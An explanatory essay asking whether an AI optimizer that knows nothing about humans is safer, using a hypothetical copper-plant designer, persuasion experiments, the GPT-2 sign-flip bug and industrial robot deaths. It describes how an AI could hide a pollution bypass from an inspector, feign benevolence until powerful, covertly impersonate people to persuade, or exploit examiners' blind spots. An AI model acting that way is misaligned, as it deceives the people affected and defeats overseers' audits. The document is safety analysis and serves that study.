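# Whether not knowing about humans prevents an optimizer from harming them

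## What it means for an optimizer not to know about humans

Researchers who study the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about whether a system is safer when it knows nothing about people. A system needs some idea of how people react in order to lie to them, flatter them or threaten them, and one that has never learned about people lacks this. Some researchers have therefore suggested training powerful AI on subjects like physics and chemistry and leaving out all information about people. Others reply that floods kill people without having any notion of them, and that a machine pursuing almost any goal hard enough could do the same.

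Both camps talk about systems that do not know or care about humans, but they often mean different things by this. Changing one example a little at a time distinguishes these meanings.

### A system that designs copper plants

Suppose a mining company asks an AI system to find the cheapest way to produce copper. The company's engineers supply data on ores, chemical reactions, furnaces, fuel and equipment prices. They supply no text, video or medical records, nor any other data about people. The system returns a plant design and a cost per tonne.

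Such a system is an optimizer, meaning that it searches for the actions or designs that score highest on some quantity, which researchers call its objective, reward or utility function. Here the objective is the cost per tonne with a minus sign in front, so cheaper designs score higher. Inspecting Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could not have shown anyone that it was going to win. But *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, 2010) observes that an inspection might have shown that it searched for winning positions rather than losing ones. An observer who knows an optimizer's objective can tell what kind of result it is searching for, but not which result it will find.

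To compare designs, the copper system needs a world model, which predicts how much ore each design would use, how hot the furnace would run, and how much metal would come out. Engineers can write a world model by hand, or the system can learn one from data. Many systems also use reinforcement learning, in which the system tries an action, receives a number as a reward, and shifts towards the actions that earned higher numbers. A reinforcement learner practising on a simulated smelter would change the valve settings many thousands of times and keep the changes that lowered the cost.

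Capability is how well a system achieves its objective across hard and unfamiliar situations, including in the physical world. A weak system for designing copper plants chooses furnaces from a catalogue. A stronger one invents a new process, and a far stronger one with machinery under its control could also build the plant it designs.

### Why ignorance looks like protection

The case for trusting the copper designer rests partly on its lack of a motive and partly on the limited range of plans it can form. The system builds every plan it considers from the parts of its world model, which are ores, furnaces and flows of heat. A plan to fool the safety inspector would need a step in which the inspector comes to believe something false, but the world model contains neither inspectors nor beliefs. Deceit is therefore missing from the set of plans the system can formulate, rather than included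 and given a low score. The same is true of blackmail, and of hiding a dangerous feature in the part of the drawings that a tired reader will skip. A longer search does not obviously change this, since it would still be a search among furnace designs.

The copper designer lacks a human model, which is information inside a system that lets it predict what people do, think or prefer. In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Kumar and Garrabrant use the term mainly for what a system learns from people's stated preferences, behaviour and approval, and they hold that modelling people is very close to manipulating them. They also argue that if a mistake turned a modest, well-defined task into optimization without limit, an abstract objective like puzzle solving would be better than one tied to human preferences. With an objective tied to human preferences, an error as small as a wrong plus or minus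 sign could make the system pursue what people least want.

That is a fair point about puzzles. Copper is different, because making it takes ore, heat and land.

### The reply that indifference is enough

Much copper ore is a sulphide, and smelting it gives off sulphur dioxide, a gas that irritates and damages the lungs. A plant can release the gas, or capture it and make sulphuric acid for sale. The copper designer compares the cost of the capture equipment with the price of acid and chooses the cheaper option. This comparison leaves out what happens to the neighbours, who get clean air if acid sells well and the gas if it sells badly. A system with an objective like this is indifferent to people, in the sense that the objective's value does not depend on what happens to them, whether or not the system knows they exist.

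The best-known statement of the danger comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI risk. In a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), he wrote that the AI neither hates nor loves people, but that "you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else."

The sentence assumes a very powerful AI. That AI has acquired molecular nanotechnology, machinery that builds things atom by atom, and could rearrange all the matter in the solar system to suit its objective. Yudkowsky argues that the outcome is then fatal unless the AI specifically considers how its changes affect living things. He acknowledges that he imagined the route by which the AI gets this machinery. The sentence therefore describes what indifference would mean in an extremely capable AI, and is not evidence that a real system will become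 that capable.

Later versions of the argument rely less on the atoms in human bodies. Yudkowsky and colleagues dismiss the resentful robot rebel as science fiction and say the danger is that human survival takes scarce resources, which AIs may have other uses for. Their AI is still superintelligent, but it works through data networks and robots, and it does harm by taking the energy supply. By 2016 Yudkowsky was describing the problem in economic terms. Leaving a person alive has an opportunity cost, because the system gives up whatever else it could have made with the same material. This wording fits the copper case better than the literal claim about atoms. An adult's body contains roughly a tenth of a gram of copper, which nobody would mine. The farmland on top of an ore deposit is worth much more to a copper producer, and so are the river and the power station.

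Caplan (2016), an economist and critic of Yudkowsky, quotes the opportunity-cost version and grants at least that AIs are not "automatically nice". Another hope is that an indifferent AI would let people live because it had no reason to go out of its way to kill them. Nate Soares, MIRI's president, responds to this in *But why would the AI kill us*, starting with the amount of energy stored in the biosphere. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, he described human deaths as a side effect of an AI using the world's resources for its own ends.

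All this makes a good case that indifference offers no protection. It doesn't establish whether any system will be capable enough to act on such a scale, or whether its best plan will then conflict with what people need. A review in Lawfare of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares, calls the book's central thesis unproven, in part because nobody has settled whether an AI with the wrong goals would succeed in overthrowing humanity. If the copper designer can do little more than read catalogues, the worst it can produce is a design for a smelter that pollutes, and an engineer who reads the drawings can add the capture equipment.

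The dirty smelter harms people by omission, because their welfare plays no part in the choice of action. Harm by manipulation works through predicting and steering what people believe or do. Yudkowsky and colleagues describe both kinds of harm. In one example, an AI takes the energy supply, which requires no knowledge of people at all. They also warn of an AI that imitates benevolence until it is powerful, because its makers would otherwise destroy it. To do this, the AI needs a fairly good understanding of its makers.

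### Four gaps that can occur separately

People can be missing from an optimizer's world model or from its objective. The argument that ignorance protects people is about the first gap, and the argument that indifference kills them is about the second. The copper designer, as first described, has both gaps, so it is easy to confuse the two arguments. Two more gaps matter once machines work alongside people. Adding equipment to the copper plant shows each of the four gaps in a system without the other three.

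First, an optimizer's objective can leave people out even when the optimizer has detailed, current information about them. Suppose the company adds a program that bargains with mine owners over the price of ore. The program has the owners' past letters, predicts how low each of them will go, and follows their reactions during the call. It is scored only on the price it gets, so the owners' welfare doesn't affect its score. This program is indifferent to people, and because it has a model of them, it can also harm them by manipulation.

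In reinforcement learning, an objective can depend on people even when the learner's world model does not represent them. Suppose a learner controls the furnace. It receives temperatures, gas flows and a reward, and the company's software subtracts points from the reward whenever the plant clinic records a breathing complaint, so the objective depends on people's health. The learner is unaware, meaning that its world model has no representation of people. It may still learn that the reward falls some hours after certain valve settings, and avoid those settings. If the clinic closed, the deductions would stop, and the learner could gradually return to those settings, because nothing in its world model would represent the closure or any harm to people.

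In the third case, the optimizer represents people as bodies but not as minds. A driverless cart carries ore across the yard. Its objective includes a heavy penalty for hitting anyone, and its sensors detect everyone nearby. Its world model treats each person as an upright, fragile object that moves at walking pace, and contains no information about what that person has seen or intends. The cart will brake for a worker in its path, but it cannot predict that a man staring at his phone is about to step out, or that a woman who has just waved it on will stay where she is. It also could not deceive either of them on purpose.

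The last and most ordinary gap is not knowing where a particular person is. A crane's control system can have a penalty for injuries, a model of human bodies and a decent model of what workers are likely to do next, and still lower its load onto a fitter kneeling behind a ladle where no camera reaches. People make the same mistake. A driver who reverses over a colleague in the blind spot knows about human beings and cares about this one, but doesn't know he is there.

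The gaps can combine, except that the furnace learner's cannot occur with the cart's or the crane's. A system with no people in its world model cannot also represent them as bodies, or know about people in general but miss a particular person. Indifference can accompany any of these gaps.

A remedy that works for one machine does not necessarily work for another. A better camera helps the crane but does not improve the conduct of the ore buyer, which already detects its counterparts. A penalty for harming people might restrain the ore buyer, but it would not help the crane, which already has one. To predict who will step into its path, the cart needs some model of what people notice and intend, which is the knowledge that advocates of ignorance would like to leave out.

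### Systems with and without human content

Some existing systems come close to the copper designer. AlphaGo Zero, a program from the laboratory DeepMind, learned the board game Go by playing against itself, given only the rules and no records of human games. DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from the sequence of its chemical units. Neither needs a concept of a person to perform extremely well, because its task is so narrow.

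Language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and Claude, learn from enormous quantities of human text by predicting how it continues. To predict the next line of an apology or a sales pitch well, a model has to learn something about the people who write and read such things, whether or not its makers intended that. Kumar and Garrabrant wrote in 2019 that an AI trained in a computer-generated virtual world seemed to them significantly less likely to develop models of humans than one trained on human text and video. If the mining company gave its copper problem to a language model and removed every mention of people from the problem's data, the model would still have learned what a safety inspector is from its earlier training.

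STEM AI is a proposal for a system much more powerful than AlphaFold but equally ignorant of people. Developers would train it only on problems in science, mathematics and engineering, and would examine its internal workings to check that its computation keeps to those subjects. The hope is to get cures for major illnesses and other technical advances from a system far less able to trick its users.

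## Which harms need a model of people

Whether STEM AI would be less able to trick its users depends on what a trick requires.

### What it takes to fool an inspector

Suppose the copper designer could save money by venting sulphur dioxide instead of capturing it, but a safety inspector would reject any plant that did this openly. The dishonest plan is to draw the capture equipment in full on the first sheet and add a bypass pipe on sheet 31 that carries the gas around that equipment. To find this plan by search, a system would have to predict four things.

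To hide a bypass on purpose, the copper designer would have to predict that somebody checks the drawings before anyone builds the plant. In its world model, a design leads straight to a plant and a cost, with no check in between. A bypass hidden on sheet 31 therefore scores the same as one in plain view on sheet 1, and the search does not favor the hidden one.

A system that did represent the check would still need to know what the inspector sees. She might study the first ten sheets and skim the other thirty. The system would then have to predict what she concludes. An engineer who sees capture equipment in a drawing tends to assume that the gas will pass through it, and the system could not learn this from chemistry alone. Finally, it would need to predict whether she will be satisfied and sign, or be suspicious and call in a colleague. This last prediction connects the trick to the objective,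 because the cheap plant gets built only if she signs.

A system unaware of people fails at the start. The ore cart, which represents people as moving bodies, would get further. With some geometry added, it could work out which objects a worker is facing, but not how the worker interprets them. A system that understood decision-making in general but knew no human psychology would be a harder case. It might plan against its operator without knowing that the operator was human. Garrabrant considers general knowledge of decision-making dangerous too, though less so than knowledge of people.

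A system without these predictions can still produce a misleading drawing if the cheapest layout happens to put the bypass on a late sheet. But if the inspector changes her reading habits, the system will not change the drawing in response.

### What systems with that knowledge can do

Unlike the copper designer, language models know about people, and researchers have measured how much these models can change people's opinions. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 people. Most of the team work at the University of Oxford or the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with an AI or human persuader for about 15 minutes, and then rated the proposal again. A control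 group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

One of the four groups of human persuaders was recruited at random, and the other three were chosen for skill or experience. The second group consisted of the top performers in a tournament with 1,154 entrants. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and they voted on which issues to argue and had about eight hours of paid preparation. The canvassers came from a fundraising firm and had typically held around 10,000 conversations. The AI beat all four groups. The table gives the shift each group produced relative to the control group, and the AI's lead over that group, in points on the 100-point scale.

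| Human persuaders | Shift they produced | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool, which let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. The AI still led by 4.1 points. Its lead disappeared only when the researchers slowed it to a debater's pace, with replies of about 55 words after a minute and a half. Without that restriction, it wrote 294 words almost at once and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 12 when slowed down. Across all the groups, human and AI, the number of claims predicted the size of the shift very well.

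So the AI won largely by volume. This counts against the idea that manipulation depends on reading the victim closely, and experiments on personalisation point the same way. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), researchers gave models a participant's age, education, party, political views and written reasons for holding an opinion. They did this through instructions, further training, and a separate model that chose among possible replies. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes the gain from this personalisation as small, but also cites a study in which messages fitted to a person's psychological profile did considerably better. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) likewise calls the evidence mixed.

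A newer experiment found a larger benefit from information about the listener. In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) had 24 people argue with a chatbot while wearing a virtual-reality headset that recorded their heart rate and pupil size. In the first half of the session, when participants did not know that the chatbot could receive these readings, they rated it 1.42 points more persuasive on a seven-point scale if it had the readings. Over the whole session, participants moved towards its position in 25 of 47 conversations with the readings and 12 of 46 without. The sample is small. The chatbot was also told to infer the person's state and adjust its tone when it got the readings, so the experiment does not separate the effect of the readings from that of the instructions.

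None of these studies included a persuader with no model of people, and it is hard to see how one could. A program that argues fluently about immigration already contains a good deal of knowledge about what people find convincing. Hackenburg and colleagues also told their AI to persuade by providing information, a strategy that earlier research had found effective, so part of the knowledge came from the experimenters. I think general knowledge of people accounts for most of the persuasive effect, and personal data about the individual adds a little. If so, making a language model a poor manipulator would require withholding knowledge of people in general, because withholding personal data alone would do little.

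Persuasion also differs from manipulation. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, distinguishes them by whether someone gives people reasons they can inspect and reject or deceives them. In practice, people may not inspect those reasons much. Hackenburg and colleagues found that false claims were associated with about as much persuasion as true ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost unrelated to whether the listener thought the persuader had made things up.

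Clear cases of manipulation also exist. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026) describes how researchers in Zurich covertly ran a language model on a Reddit forum where users invite others to change their minds. The model posed as a rape victim and as a trauma counsellor, among other people, and changed minds more often than about 98 percent of human users. Choosing such a disguise depends on predicting what readers will conclude from it, which the copper designer cannot do. However, when Akbulut and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in three countries, how often the model used manipulative techniques did not consistently predict how well it changed beliefs or behaviour.

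How much this matters outside a paid survey is less clear. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. In their fourth experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. The AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by about 7, but neither effect was detectable in a new donation decision some months later. Linch objects that fractions of a pound may be a poor guide to real donations, and places current AI somewhere between an ordinary person and an ordinary professional at persuasion in the broad sense. A short-lived effect could still be enough to mislead an inspector, though, because it only has to last until she signs.

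### Why ignorance makes an audit worth more

Kumar and Garrabrant's main argument is about that signature. In *Thoughts on Human Models* they imagine a city that wants a powerful AI to design its mass transit system. The developers are fairly confident, but not certain, that the AI is safe. They run it in isolation on data from an invented city, and then on stranger invented cities. Each time it returns a sensible-looking network with supporting arguments and statistics. The developers must then decide whether to build what it designs for the real city.

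How strongly people's approval of a design indicates that it is good depends on whether the AI that produced it has a model of people. What people want after thinking it over can differ from what they approve of when they have an afternoon to decide. A system that learns from examiners' approval of transport networks learns both what makes a network good and what makes one look good. Where these differ, it can satisfy the examiners at the expense of the passengers. If the system has no information about examiners, a design that looks good to them is better evidence that it is good. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to an exam: a student who studied the subject and a student who studied only past papers may get the same mark, but the second student's mark is weaker evidence of what they know.

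Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that half of a system's designs are good, and that examiners pass 90 percent of the good ones and 10 percent of the bad ones. Out of 1,000 designs, 450 good ones and 50 bad ones pass, so an approved design has a 90 percent chance of being good. Now suppose the system chooses designs partly for how they look to examiners, and as a result 80 percent of the bad ones pass. Then 450 good ones and 400 bad ones pass, and an approved design has about a 53 percent chance of being good.

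The benefit of ignorance shrinks when good designs are rare. An ignorant system can't aim at the examiners' blind spots, but the blind spots are still there, and some bad designs will get through. If only one design in a hundred is good, the careful examiners will pass 9 good designs and 99 bad ones out of every 1,000 from the ignorant system, so only one approved design in twelve is good.

What raters approve of can differ from what is good. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) describes training an early language model to summarise articles, using 60,000 comparisons in which paid raters judged four summaries at a time. The model learned to copy whole sentences from the article because the raters, who wanted to work quickly, had found that a copied sentence was a safe choice. They even preferred the article's first three sentences to a summary written by a person, though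 the researchers disagreed. The model had learned what hurried raters choose, which was not quite what OpenAI wanted. Nobody was harmed, and the copied summaries were much more accurate than the ones the model had written before this training.

Kumar and Garrabrant concede that keeping a system ignorant does not entirely remove the problem. When examiners find a flaw in a design, the developers debug the system and run it again. They stop when the examiners find nothing wrong, either because the design is good or because the examiners missed its flaws. This process selects for designs that fool the examiners, even though neither the developers nor the system intended it. With the first set of numbers above, a single run has a 5 percent chance of producing a bad design that passes. If the developers keep running fresh versions until one passes, that version has a 10 percent chance of being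 bad. A team that repairs only the faults it can see will probably do worse, since its repairs leave the hidden faults in place.

They argue that this pressure is much weaker than the pressure inside a system that models people. A team might debug its software twenty times, whereas the GPT‑2 raters supplied tens of thousands of judgements. A learner can pick up a trick from such judgements without any concept of the people making them, as a simulated robot hand did when it learned to look as if it had grasped a ball. The difference seems right for engineers working by hand. If a company automated the testing and revising, it could run thousands of rounds overnight, and I expect much of the difference would disappear.

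### When a mistake has human values in it

Kumar and Garrabrant ask which software bugs would be worst. They suggest considering all the systems that differ from the intended one by a small error, since developers might build any of them by accident. Ideally, all of these systems would be safe. One such error they warn about is a wrong plus or minus sign.

OpenAI's researchers ran into this error in the same GPT‑2 project, while also training the model to continue stories in a cheerful tone. The program rewarded text that the raters would like and penalised text that drifted too far from ordinary language. One night, after someone had reorganised the code, a bug reversed the sign of the reward. According to OpenAI, this would usually have produced gibberish, but the bug also reversed the sign of the penalty, so the model kept writing natural language while it was trained towards the lowest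 possible ratings. The raters had instructions to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model soon wrote nothing else. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only when training had finished.

The same mistake in the copper designer would produce the most expensive plant it could draw, perhaps with platinum pipes. The plant would be useless and might pollute, but the system would not be seeking out what people most dislike, because it has no information about that. The GPT‑2 model had learned how the raters scored text, so it could pursue low scores as easily as high ones. OpenAI lost only a training run. The episode shows how this failure works, but not how often it would happen in a more powerful system.

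Bugs also make manipulation more likely to succeed. If a bug causes a system to do something its developers would object to, such as breaking out of its secure environment, a good psychological model helps it predict what they will overlook and how they will react.

One of three further dangers Kumar and Garrabrant list is that a hostile party can threaten to hurt people unless an AI that cares about their welfare cooperates. They classify this as a bug, which seems wrong to me, since a blackmailer can threaten any system that has a goal, however well it is built. Someone could threaten to burn down one of the copper designer's smelters. Giving a system human values changes what the blackmailer threatens, and torturing a person is worse than burning a smelter.

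Another danger is what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls mind crime, the mistreatment of beings that exist only inside a computation. A detailed enough model of a person might share whatever makes a person matter morally, including the ability to suffer, and a system that ran millions of such models to test its plans might hurt them all. The last danger is unexpected agents. To predict someone who makes plans, a system may have to search through possible planners, and it could end up running one with aims of its own. Kumar and Garrabrant think modelling people raises this risk only slightly. Both dangers arise only if a model of human preferences comes close to being a simulated human, so they are more speculative than the argument about audits.

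### Telling physics from psychology

By 2021 Garrabrant had a different main reason for caution, which the 2019 essay did not mention. He said that modelling people is close to manipulating them, meaning that an overseer looking inside a system would have great difficulty telling which of the two it was doing. He did not mean that a system that models people is likely to start manipulating them.

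Suppose the transit system predicts that the chief examiner will misread a table of costs. An honest system would redraw the table, while a dishonest one would leave it alone. Both would contain the same prediction, so an overseer who found it would learn little about whether the system was honest. It would be easier to tell that prediction from a calculation about rails and concrete, because the two would look quite different. Garrabrant thought that researchers who really tried for twenty years might learn to separate thinking about physics from thinking about people, but he saw no hope of separating the helpful use of a human model from the manipulative one.

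If he is right, ignorance of people has the practical advantage that overseers can enforce it. They can treat any sign that the system is modeling a person as an alarm, without having to work out why it is doing so. This requires overseers to understand the system's internals well enough to notice such signs.

Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind who debated the question with Garrabrant, agrees that overseeing a system gets harder as its work comes closer to manipulation, but he is more optimistic about managing it. He thinks that how much a system learns about people depends mostly on its task, so a physics system will learn little about them and a sales system will learn a great deal, whoever trains it. He conceded during the debate that if people grade a system's reasoning as well as its answers, the grades carry information about people. He guessed that this might give a physics system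 ten times as much information about people, though he said he had made the number up.

Grading only the answers is also risky, because the system then has to search at length for its own way of reasoning, and may end up reasoning in ways its overseers cannot follow. Garrabrant accepted that this danger was real, but was not sure which of the two dangers was greater.

### What ignorance costs

Shah's larger objection is that a system kept ignorant of people will not be very useful. He argues that each bit of information about what people want halves the number of behaviours the system has to choose among, so 20 bits cut it by a factor of about a million. Choosing the behaviour people want takes a great many bits, and a system that has them all understands people very well. If developers withhold some of them, the system is less able to identify that behaviour. He also expects the protection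 from ignorance to fade in systems far more intelligent than people.

Kumar and Garrabrant concede much of this. People who write down an objective by hand usually leave out something they care about, which is why many researchers want machines to learn objectives from people. Even a system that could prove any theorem, or build materials atom by atom, would not make the future good by itself, because somebody would still have to decide what to do with it. Garrabrant saw only a small chance of getting through the dangers of advanced AI with systems that do not model people, but argued that the idea deserved attention because he was not satisfied with any of the alternatives. Shah would put few resources into it, although he favours steering AI towards physics and engineering and away from sales and marketing.

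Their disagreement matters least for problems like AlphaFold's, where a laboratory can measure a protein's shape without relying on anyone's opinion. But the quality of a transit network depends on where people live, how far they will walk and what they are afraid of at night. An honest designer without this information could still put the stations in the wrong places.

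## Industrial robots that injure workers they cannot detect

An AI system must predict what a safety inspector will notice in order to mislead her, but a machine can crush her without predicting anything about her. Industrial robots have killed workers in this way since 1979. These robots are much simpler than the copper designer, and most are not optimizers, because they repeat movements an engineer chose in advance instead of searching for a plan. They are useful examples here because nobody can attribute the deaths to a clever plan.

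### A body as one more load

To program a robot arm, an engineer stores a series of positions and the speed at which the arm should pass through them. As the arm moves, its controller measures the joints many times a second, compares the result with the position that the program calls for at that moment, and drives the motors to close the gap. Engineers call this cycle a control loop. In its simplest form, the push is proportional to the gap:

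Force = k × (target position − actual position)

Suppose the stiffness k is 20,000 newtons per metre, and something stops the arm 5 centimetres short of its target. The arm then pushes with 1,000 newtons, about the weight of 100 kilograms. If the obstacle stays put while the program moves the target further away, the push grows until the motors reach their limit.

When a heavy casting makes the arm lag, the control loop makes up for it, as it should in normal production. The loop responds the same way when a man's chest makes the arm lag, because the controller has no other information about what is in the way. Murashov et al., safety researchers at the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), wrote in 2016 that most industrial robots "are unaware of their surroundings".

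*Robot-related fatality involving a U.S. manufacturing plant employee* (Sanderson, Collins and McGlothlin, 1986) describes a NIOSH investigation of a death in July 1984. A hydraulic robot took hot castings out of a machine, dipped them in a tank and fed them to a press, in a 27-step cycle that lasted about a minute. A 34-year-old operator with 15 years' experience went inside the robot's range while it was running, perhaps to blow scrap metal off the floor with an air hose. The back of the robot swung round and pinned him against a steel post. The robot stalled but kept pressing on his chest, because it had not finished its programmed path. A man at the next machine heard the hose hissing for 10 to 15 minutes before he went to look. Co-workers could not release the operator with the robot's hand-held control unit, and the director of manufacturing finally freed him with a unit from another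 robot. The operator died five days later.

The company had installed the post to stop the arm if it swung out of control. Neither the operator nor the management had realized that the post left a gap where the robot could crush someone.

### Flat Rock, Akashi and Goseong

Robert Williams, the first person known to have died in this way, was 25 and worked at Ford's casting plant in Flat Rock, Michigan. The plant kept its castings in a five-storey rack, and one-ton carts with mechanical arms fetched them. In January 1979 Williams climbed to the third level of the rack, where one of the carts struck him from behind. Judge Sullivan, in a 1987 opinion for the Michigan Court of Appeals, wrote that Williams had gone in to investigate a malfunction, but according to the Computer History Museum's *What Happened on January 25th*, he was fetching a part himself because the robot was too slow. (The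 judge dates the accident to the 26th, the museum to the 25th.) The machine kept working after it hit him, and Layne's *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (2023) reports that nobody found him for another 30 minutes. His family argued in court that the robot had no safety mechanisms, not even a warning noise, and a jury ordered the manufacturer to pay them $10 million.

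Kenji Urada, a 37-year-old maintenance worker, died on 4 July 1981 at a Kawasaki Heavy Industries plant in Akashi, Japan. He had gone to check a faulty robot. Opening the safety barrier would have cut the robot's power, but Urada jumped over the barrier and then apparently started the robot by accident. It pinned him against a neighbouring machine, and the other workers did not know how to turn the robot off. Sanderson and colleagues list four robot deaths in Japan. The first seems to be Urada's, though they do not name him. In another, a worker started a welding robot while a colleague was still within its reach.

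The robot that killed a man in Goseong, South Korea, in November 2023 had sensors. It lifted boxes of bell peppers onto pallets, and the man, who worked for a company that installs such robots, was there to check that it was working properly. Its arms grabbed him and pressed him against a conveyor belt. An early report, The Korea Times' *S. Korean worker killed by industrial robot* (2023), attributed the death to the robot's apparent failure to tell him from the boxes. A police official soon disputed this in CBS News' *Industrial robot crushes worker to death* (2023), saying it was "clearly not" a case of a robot confusing a human with a box, since the machine was not sophisticated enough for that. Security video showed the man approaching with a box in his hands, which had probably triggered the robot.

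His distinction is sound, because a system can mistake a person for a box only if it has some category for people, and this robot's sensors were there to identify boxes. If the official is right, the sensors correctly detected a box and the robot reached for it, so a more accurate box detector would not have saved the man holding the box.

Investigators often blame the victims. Sanderson and colleagues suggest that the operator's behaviour may have been the main cause of the 1984 death, because his training had warned him not to enter while the robot was running. According to The Star's *An industrial robot crushed a worker to death* (2023), police in Goseong said that early evidence pointed to human error more than to a fault in the machine. In 1985 the United Nations' International Labour Organization attributed most robot accidents to human error, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Robots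 May Imperil Safety, Group Warns*. Some of these workers certainly broke the rules. But when a machine cannot detect people, only the person can notice the danger, so a lapse that a better-equipped machine would have caught can be fatal.

### Who gets hurt, and during what work

Layne made the most careful count of deaths involving robots in the United States. He searched the government's census of fatal work injuries for words such as "robot" and "driverless", and read each case to confirm that a robot was involved. He found 41 deaths between 1992 and 2017. The robot was fixed in place in 34 of these cases, and in 32 of the 41 it hit or caught the person while moving under its own power.

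Someone was doing maintenance on the robot in at least 24 of the 41 deaths. Layne could identify the kind of maintenance in 17 of these, and in 12 of those 17 the worker was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault. The true share of deaths involving maintenance is probably higher, because many of the older records are too short to show what was happening. Maintenance is recorded in 8 of the 19 deaths up to 2004 and in 16 of the 22 after that, when the descriptions were fuller.

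Maintenance is dangerous because it takes people past the barriers that normally protect them. A jammed robot can also look switched off when it is only waiting for a signal, which the repair may supply. Layne describes a worker who died after an accidentally tripped light sensor set a robotic platform moving. Another was pulling debris from a laser-guided forklift when it restarted and crushed him. A third had climbed on top of a robot to look for his tools when the moulding machine began its next cycle.

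Even the total is uncertain. NIOSH researchers had earlier counted at least 61 deaths for a shorter period, 1992 to 2015, as IndustryWeek's *Robot Safety* reports. The counts may differ partly because "robot" has no agreed definition, and Layne thinks his search missed some cases. By either count, robots killed about two American workers a year. That number stayed roughly level over the period, while yearly installations of industrial robots worldwide grew from about 50,000 to 400,000. This is only weak evidence that each robot became less dangerous, because it compares American deaths with worldwide installations.

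Injuries are much more common than deaths. In South Korea, which has more robots per worker than any other country, *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* counts 369 accidents that injured operators between 2009 and 2019, all but 14 of them in manufacturing. Of 36 Swedish injuries that Sanderson and colleagues cite, 15 happened during repair, programming or setup, but 14 happened while the robot was working normally. In the Los Angeles Times' *Japan Workers Killed by Industrial Robots*, a Japanese Labour Ministry official said that robots killed ten workers in the nine years to 1987, six of them by making an unexpected movement, such as turning left instead of right.

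### How much each remedy needs to know about people

Engineers have found several ways to prevent these injuries, and they differ in how much information about people the machine itself receives.

A fence keeps people out of the space that the robot's arm can reach, without giving the robot any information about them. It has to physically block their way. Sanderson and colleagues say that chains, ropes and painted lines only warn people, and that a more dangerous robot may need a six-foot chain-link fence. The plant where an operator died in 1984 had only rails, with openings of 19 and 32 inches at the ends. After the death, the company put up a fence that covered the openings.

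People still need a way in, so the fence has a gate, and an interlock stops the robot when the gate opens. The interlock detects whether the gate is open, not whether a person is inside. Urada's barrier had such a switch, but jumping over the barrier did not trip it. The 1984 robot also had an interlocked gate, but the operator did not go through it. According to the CDC, NIOSH's parent agency, he probably climbed over, under or around the rail.

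A light curtain is a row of beams across an opening, and the robot stops when anything breaks one of them, whether a person, a pallet or a dropped glove. NIOSH's *Request for Assistance in Preventing the Injury of Workers by Robots* (1984) recommended interlocked gates, backed up by motion sensors, light curtains or floor sensors. For work that has to happen within the robot's reach, it also called for a second worker standing by who could turn the robot off, so that a person supplied the awareness the robot lacked. Presence sensing can be too coarse, though. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, a study of severe injuries reported to the US workplace-safety regulator, calls for guards and sensors that detect individual extremities, and for measures to limit finger amputations.

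#### Keeping a safe distance

A robot that shares its floor with people needs to know where they are and how fast the distance is closing. Engineers call this speed and separation monitoring. The rule for it comes from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification from the International Organization for Standardization, and the 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, has taken it over. The robot must come to rest before a person can reach it, so the protective distance is a sum of everything that can use up the space between them:

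Sp = Sh + Sr + Ss + C + Zd + Zr

The table explains each term, using a hypothetical robot as an example. The robot's arm is moving towards a person at 1 metre per second. It takes 0.1 seconds to react and another 0.3 seconds to brake evenly to a halt.

| Term | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sh | How far the person walks while the robot reacts and brakes | 1.6 m/s × 0.4 s = 0.64 m |
| Sr | How far the robot moves before it starts to brake | 1.0 m/s × 0.1 s = 0.10 m |
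| Ss | How far the robot moves while braking | 0.15 m |
| C | How far a hand can reach into the sensed area before the sensor registers it | 0.10 m |
| Zd | Error in the person's measured position | 0.08 m |
| Zr | Error in the robot's own position | 0.02 m |
| Sp | Protective distance | 1.09 m |

If the person comes closer than 1.09 metres, the robot has to stop or slow down. A robot moving at a quarter of that speed and braking in 0.1 seconds would need only about 0.56 metres.

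More than half of the 1.09 metres comes from the person's own walking. The standard uses a default speed of 1.6 metres per second when the system does not measure how fast people are moving, and the calculation assumes the person walks straight at the robot without stopping. Workers usually see an arm coming and step back. The formula ignores this, so the robot does not have to predict whether a particular worker has noticed it. The drawback is that the robot needs more floor space and loses time, because it also stops for people who would not have walked into it.

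#### Limiting the force

If a robot has to touch people, for example when it works on the same part as a person, its designers need to know what a body can tolerate. ISO/TS 15066 sets separate limits for different parts of the body. Where a robot could clamp someone's chest against a fixed object, as happened in 1984, the limit is 140 newtons, roughly the weight of 14 kilograms. The arm in the earlier example would exceed that limit when it was 7 millimetres short of its target.

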